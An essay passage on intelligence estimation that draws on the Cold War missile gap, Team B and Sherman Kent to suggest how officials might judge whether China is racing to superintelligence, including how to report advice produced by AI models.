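Rival analyses help if they begin from different assumptions. The Air Force's dissents moved the missile estimates in the wrong direction. In 1976 the CIA invited outside experts, known as Team B, to challenge its view of the Soviet Union. Most were hawks, and they exaggerated several Soviet programmes. A better exercise on China would have one team assume that Beijing is racing to superintelligence and another assume that it isn't. Each would have to predict what Beijing will do about, for example, pooling or importing chips. Later events would then count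 as evidence for or against each team's assumption. If the teams use AI, they should use different models, and at least one group should reach its own view before consulting any model.

Analysts should also state how confident they are and separate what they have observed from what they have inferred. Kent did this well, distinguishing solid evidence about the missile's performance from poor evidence about its numbers, but the note remained an unpublished draft. An estimate of 140 to 200 launchers looks much less precise if the analysts add that they have found none. The same applies to advice from an AI. A minister learns more from "four of five runs recommended a conventional threat" than from one confident paragraph, particularly if the report also names the model and includes the instructions it received.

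Satellites revealed how many missiles the Soviet Union had, which these procedures could not have done. But satellites can't show what the chips in a data centre are doing, so officials may have to make decisions about AI while their evidence is still as limited as Kent's was. They would do better to choose reversible measures, such as planning an emergency programme without starting it, because a rival is likely to respond to a real programme long before anybody discovers that it was unnecessary.
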